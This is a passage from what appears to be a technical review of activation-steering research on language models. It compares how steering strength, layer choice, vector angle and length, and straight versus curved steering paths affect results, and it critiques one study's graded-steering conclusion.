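Some behaviours don't follow this pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three kinds of response in a model with 35 billion parameters:

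- Steering towards autonomy or deference had a growing effect until the output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse, while high strengths led to a different but stable behaviour.
- For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering made the model ask the user less often, but no other action took the place of asking.

A probe's accuracy on a trait did not predict whether steering that trait would work. The probe for risk calibration had a higher R² (0.795) than the probe for deference (0.737), but steering worked for deference and failed for risk calibration.

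The choice of layer can explain some of these failures. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final step, which turns activations into words, to earlier layers and measured how often it gave the right answer. Across 24 two-way concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small network trained on activations from layer 5 of 26 could predict the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with over 90% accuracy, but steering had no effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. Billa measured the probability of a single word, so the study tests whether steering works but not whether it sets a degree.

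### One coefficient, different effects

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering in ordinary chat with its effect when the model works as an agent, using tools over several steps. The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect changed with steering strength in four of five cases. If both effects were proportional to strength, the ratio would be constant, so in those four cases at least one of them was not. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, which means the agent effect was about 7% of the chat effect at one strength and about 11% larger than it at another.

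In all five cases, moving an S-shaped curve sideways explained the difference between settings better than stretching it vertically. For Llama, the coefficient at the curve's midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting, but in one test of Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. The same coefficient may therefore produce different degrees in different settings. These curves again come from yes-or-no scores. In OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response rose to almost 1 at a coefficient of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after the output had become incoherent.

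An average can also hide inputs whose scores move the wrong way. Suppose a coefficient of 1 raises the score by 1 for 80% of inputs and lowers it by 1 for the rest, and a coefficient of 2 doubles both changes. The average change doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, but the scores of a fifth of the inputs fall twice as far. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that many steering vectors work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. In tests on 36 sets of questions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the difference vectors for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Braun's explanation is that a straight direction is often a poor approximation to how a model represents a behaviour.

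Researchers can sometimes set a degree without knowing exactly how the output changes with steering strength. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a search for the coefficient that makes a model switch its choice at a chosen point in a lottery game, where a higher switching point means more aversion to risk. The search tries a few widely spaced coefficients, then repeatedly halves the most promising interval until the switching point is close enough to the target. This only requires the switching point to keep moving in one direction as the coefficient increases within the interval, so a successful search is evidence that the degrees are ordered but not that they are evenly spaced.

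### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is at right angles to the steering direction:

| Coefficient | Position along the direction | Cosine similarity to the direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.97 | 4.12 |

An activation's position along the direction rises in proportion to the steering coefficient, but its cosine similarity with the direction levels off. Later layers rescale activations, so their response may depend more on the cosine similarity than on the position. The same coefficient also turns a long activation less than a short one, so it steers some tokens more than others.

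Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether a concept is represented in an activation's direction or its length. They studied truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes worked about as well when every activation had the same length, while probes that used only the length did little better than guessing.

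Each concept had two classes, so the result does not show how the models represent degrees. It is compatible with the idea that the models represent "scorching" as "hot" multiplied by a larger number, because enlarging only the temperature part of an activation would change the angle of the whole activation.

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated each activation to a chosen cosine similarity and varied its length separately. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, lengthening the activation to 1.2 times its original length reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They didn't test longer activations, which might have worked better.

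Turning an activation toward a direction without lengthening it may leave less room for other information. If the activation starts at right angles to the direction, turning it to a cosine similarity of 0.7 shrinks the part that doesn't lie along the direction to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of its original size. Lengthening the result by a factor of 1.2 brings that part back to 86%. Reaching the same cosine similarity by addition keeps that part at full size but makes the activation 1.4 times as long. At high strengths, addition preserved fluency better than turning at a fixed length.

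### Steering "some" towards "not all"

People usually take "some" to mean "not all", but they seldom take "warm" to mean "not hot". In April 2026, Cho tested whether steering could reproduce such differences, using 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words from earlier research. GPT-4o wrote the sentences in sets of three, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and its versions with "all" and "not all".

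Cho got one steering direction for every pair by subtracting activations for sentences like the "all" sentence from those for sentences like the "not all" sentence. Cho then added a multiple of this direction to the activation for the "some" sentence, and counted the result as a "not all" reading if its cosine similarity was higher to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence. Because Cho steered the activations outside the model, the test measures similarity between activations, not how a model answers or continues the text.

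In uniform steering, every pair gets the same coefficient. In graded steering, Cho sorted the pairs into five grades and gave grade A the largest coefficient and grade E the smallest. The table shows the increase in "not all" readings, or the equivalent for other pairs, in Llama 3:

| Grade | Example | Uniform steering | Graded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | some, all | 83 points | 83 points |
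| B | warm, hot | 92 points | 79 points |
| C | good, excellent | 81 points | 30 points |
| D | big, enormous | 91 points | 4 points |
| E | pretty, beautiful | 94 points | 0.1 points |

Uniform steering erased the original differences between pairs. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the readings before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. Graded steering preserved some of the differences, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Cho concludes that the models' activations encode graded sensitivity and that steering can recover it.

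The results don't support this conclusion, because the experimenter assigned the strengths. Grade E moved least when it received the weakest push, but it moved further than grade A in all four models when every grade received the same push. The grades are also questionable, since "warm" and "hot" are in the second-highest grade even though Cho gives them as an example of a weak inference.

The correlation with the original readings is not strong evidence either. Weak steering leaves a pair close to its original reading, which helps preserve the original order. Shuffling the coefficients among the pairs would show how much of the correlation this explains.

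A better test would find the coefficient at which each pair switches. Let h, a and n be the activations for the "some", "all" and "not all" sentences, and suppose a and n have the same length. With steering direction v, the reading switches when (h + αv)·(n − a) = 0, which gives

α = h·(a − n) / (v·(n − a)).

If v·(n − a) is positive, strong enough steering will always produce the "not all" reading, so we should expect uniform steering to change most readings. The strength at which the reading switches is more informative and does not depend on assigned grades. A lower switching strength for pairs where people draw the inference more often would be evidence of graded sensitivity in the activations.

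### Straight and curved paths

All of these methods steer in a straight line, which can miss the middle of a curved scale, as it did on the half-circle from "never" to "always". *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice.

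The researchers averaged the activations for each answer at a late layer. The straight path between two averages h₀ and h₁ is (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t going from 0 to 1. For the curved path, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components, fitted a smooth curve through the averages for all the answers, and moved along it.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Straight paths made it jump between answers that were not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any answer on the scale. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted another curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it:

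| Task | Straight path | Curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average, but some of that gain may come from replacing less of the activation. Curved steering changed only the 64 principal components, while straight steering replaced the whole activation and so could also erase other information about the prompt. A fairer comparison would restrict the straight path to the same 64 components.

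Another experiment in the study avoids this problem. The researchers chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched within 32 of the components for activations that would produce them. The paths they found were closer to the curve than a straight line, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. So the shape of the path does seem to matter, although the match is weakest for ages, the only true quantity among the four.

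The curved path also benefits from more information. It passes through the average activation for every answer, so we would expect the model to give those answers in order. To move from "warm" to "scorching" this way, researchers would already need the activation for "hot". A stronger test would be to leave some ages out when fitting the curve, then check whether they still appear in the right places.

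*The Shape of Beliefs*, from February 2026, made a similar comparison of straight and curved steering. Llama 3.2 1B read long lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 and predicted the next one. To move the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500, the straight method added half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. The curved method followed a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between.

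Steering along the curved path reached a mean of 500 with a spread still close to 100, while the straight path made the spread too wide. The study shows this improvement in a graph but does not summarize it in a single number. A related method, which followed a curve fitted to probe directions, kept the right spread only between about 300 and 500.

Straight steering would work perfectly here in the simplified model from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Going halfway in that model averages the log probabilities of the two distributions. For a number n and standard deviation σ, this gives

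½[−(n − 300)²/2σ² − (n − 700)²/2σ²] = −(n − 500)²/2σ² + constant,

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original spread. The failure in Llama must therefore come from something the simplified model leaves out. One possibility is that Llama's probabilities for numbers far from the mean don't follow a normal distribution.

A curved path should also help more for some concepts than for others. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved method is most effective where the activations are strongly curved. If the degrees of a concept lie close to a straight line, simple addition may work almost as well.
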